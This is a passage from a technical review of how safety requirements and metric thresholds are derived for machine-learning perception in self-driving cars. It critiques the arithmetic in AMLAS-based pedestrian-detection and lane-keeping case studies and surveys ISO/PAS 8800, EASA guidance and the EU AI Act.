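Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) found similar gaps in their survey of the research literature, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. They warn that high or low recall doesn't translate directly into safe or unsafe operation, and that suitable safety metrics often depend on the application. They found only one proposal for an objective benchmark of dataset requirements. The proposal is to list the concepts that matter in a domain, with their variations, and check how many of them a dataset covers.

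They also cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave the same label only 81% of the time. Labelling pedestrians may be easier than labelling web pages, but every accuracy threshold depends on the quality of the labels used to measure it.

### AMLAS: from a safety requirement to a model

AMLAS, the guidance behind the pedestrian example in the opening section, gives developers a process for making these choices. Its six stages cover the component's scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers add evidence to the component's safety case.

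In the stage that matters most for metrics, developers turn a safety requirement into requirements for the model. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, ask for at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness to changes in conditions, such as rain or glare. They say a single threshold is rarely enough. Developers can check the thresholds by asking experts to review them or by simulating how the system behaves when its component meets them.

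The simulation is the more informative check because it can reveal that the car still crashes even when the component meets every threshold. However, Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that AMLAS doesn't give detailed methods for writing the requirements. Two case studies show how difficult it is to write them.

### Detecting pedestrians at a crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start with a requirement for the whole car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They derive three requirements for the detector:

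- When the car is 50 m from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it.
- Miss a pedestrian in no more than one of five frames.
- Place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position.

The 50 m limit is reasonable, but the explanation for it is wrong. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that a car travelling at 60 km/h loses 20 km/h per second and needs about 50 m to stop. At that rate, it would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, covering 25 m. The 50 m is how far it would travel in three seconds without braking. The extra 25 m gives the car 1.5 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and react, or lets it brake at half the assumed 0.57 g, which would be more comfortable.

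The limit of one miss in five frames has a clearer basis, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. But its wording is ambiguous. If it means 20% of frames overall, the detector could miss a pedestrian in nine consecutive frames out of 45, during which the car would travel 5 m. If it applies to every group of five consecutive frames, a detector that misses 20% of frames at random would violate it in 26% of groups.

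The justification is weakest in linking the test to the requirements. Gauerhof and colleagues measured the log-average miss rate, a standard score that averages a detector's miss rates over several levels of false alarms. It was 29% for all pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. They set no limit for this score, and because it is averaged over those levels, it can't be compared with the required limit of one miss in five frames. They lacked the software to test that limit directly, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the detector meets its requirement.

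The data were also a poor match for the car's intended use. Most of the pedestrians were very close to the car instead of 50 m away, and none of the recordings came from the United Kingdom, where the car was meant to drive. The miss rate for the smallest pedestrians was lower in snow (39%) than overall (47%), but this doesn't show that snow helps detection, because the snow was on the ground, not falling, and most of the videos came from one location. Gauerhof and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps, which they found by checking the dataset against written requirements.

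### Keeping a car in its lane

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) go further and derive numerical limits for the model. The car in their study follows a motorway lane at 31 m/s, using a network that finds the lane markings in camera images.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
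| Perception | Sideways error above 0.66 m for no more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7×10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared error below 0.66 m |

The perception requirement is sensible because it limits how long an error may last. Another requirement equates 94 frames with 0.94 seconds, so 143 frames is about 1.4 seconds. The problem is in how Shahbeigi and colleagues turn the perception requirement into limits for the network.

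The paper first calculates that the network may be wrong in at most 2.7% of cases, a minimum accuracy of 0.973. It then lowers the minimum to 0.889, citing protection elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation. This allows about four times as many errors, and the paper gives no calculation for the change.

The 2.7% is itself doubtful. To allow for errors that persist, they assume that the failure probability grows by 5% per frame. Their figure follows if P is the initial probability and

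P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P = 6×10⁻¹⁰

This gives P = 0.027, but the supposed probability passes 1 about halfway through the sequence and exceeds 27 by the end. Capping it at 1 would raise the limit on P to about 0.24. Another limit, 0.798 for undetected frames, matches a calculation that treats 94 frames as independent (0.798⁹⁴ is about 6×10⁻¹⁰). The first calculation therefore assumes that the camera's errors persist, while the second assumes that the same camera's errors are independent.

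The calculation also applies 6×10⁻¹⁰ to a single sequence of 143 frames. At 100 frames per second, an hour contains about 2,500 such sequences. If each had that probability of failure, the total failure rate would be about 1.5×10⁻⁶ per hour, 150 times the limit for the whole car.

The final requirements also include a redundant accuracy limit of 0.889. A network that meets the other two limits, a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995, is wrong in at most 9.5% of cases, so its accuracy is at least 0.905. Together, the three limits still allow an error rate more than three times the 2.7% from which Shahbeigi and colleagues derived them.

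The position requirement has a simpler fault. It compares mean squared error, which is in square metres, with a limit of 0.66 m. A network that was 0.8 m off in every image would have a mean squared error of 0.64 square metres and would pass, although its error in every image would exceed the limit.

The limits for the network don't yet support the claim of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. This doesn't prove that the car would be unsafe, and the paper leaves the full derivations to later work. The first step to recheck is the change from 0.973 to 0.889, because a team that relaxes a threshold after seeing validation results learns less when the network passes.

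Neither case study covers a finished system in use on the road, so neither can show that its method prevents accidents. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Richard Hawkins of the University of York co-wrote both case studies, as well as AMLAS and the literature survey.

### What the rules ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, appeared in December 2024. Hawkins also wrote a worked example for the British Standards Institution, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). The example lists requirements for developers to justify their safety requirements, give every test case pass/fail criteria and report any conditions in which the component doesn't meet its requirements. None of the listed requirements prescribes a particular metric or threshold.

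In the example, a car must recognise stop signs. The component has to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, place it within 1.2 m of its true position and rarely report a sign that isn't there. Hawkins combines these three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, but says developers must still show that meeting this threshold satisfies all three.

A detector can pass the average-precision threshold without meeting the requirement to find 95% of the signs. Suppose it finds 90% of the signs without any false alarms and never finds the other 10%, however low the confidence cut-off. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, but it misses twice as many signs as the requirement allows.

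The wording of a requirement can make its limit ambiguous. In the example, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where none exists. Read literally, this could allow false alarms in 99% of frames. Paterson and colleagues use the same example but state the limit clearly as a probability below 1% per frame.

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency similarly asks applicants to define metrics for a component's performance and reliability but lets them choose the values. The second issue of the guidance dates from March 2024, and in November 2025 the agency published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for comment. Existing aviation standards set performance requirements for particular functions, but Pai notes that they don't cover machine learning, which is one reason to derive limits from the system's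 safety target.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further and makes setting targets in advance a legal duty. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. It doesn't specify which metrics to use or how strict the thresholds must be. Under the original text, these requirements would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

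The duty doesn't apply directly to the cars in the two case studies, because cars have their own approval laws. The Act only requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws.

### Do numerical targets inform or mislead?

Engineers who distrust numerical targets can point to cases where a system scores well but is dangerous, such as the intersection scene from Gamerdinger and colleagues, in which F1 stayed high as a collision approached. *LSM* (2024), which proposes a safety score for lane detection, also reports a test case where the performance metrics were low but the car was safe, with a safety score of 0.95. A team that relied on performance metrics could approve the dangerous system and reject the safe one. Both papers say that performance and safety usually go together, but the exceptions still matter because accidents are also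 rare.

A deeper objection is that a failure rate makes errors look random. If a network can't recognise a certain kind of worn lane marking, it may fail every time one appears. Shahbeigi and colleagues accept that a probability target can't deal with such faults and that developers have to remove them. ISO 26262 makes a similar distinction. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees explained that the standard sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but relies on a careful development process for software.

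The best argument for numerical targets is that learned components leave few alternatives. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that learned perception will never be perfect. Nobody knows how to define formally what makes an image contain a car, so engineers have to rely on tests, including ones that estimate error rates. Without a limit, they have no agreed basis for rejecting an error rate of 5% or 20%.

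Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Shahbeigi and colleagues published the limits and assumptions of the lane-centring derivation, so readers can check it. If they had only required the network to be "sufficiently reliable", nobody could have noticed that the accuracy limit was redundant or that the position limit had the wrong unit.

The argument for numerical targets is stronger, as long as engineers set each target before testing and can trace it to a way people could get hurt. They can then use safety performance indicators to check the target's assumptions during operation. Engineers also need a separate rule for repeatable faults. Under the strict rule proposed by Shahbeigi and colleagues, any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and the team must go back through the safety process whatever the average error rate.
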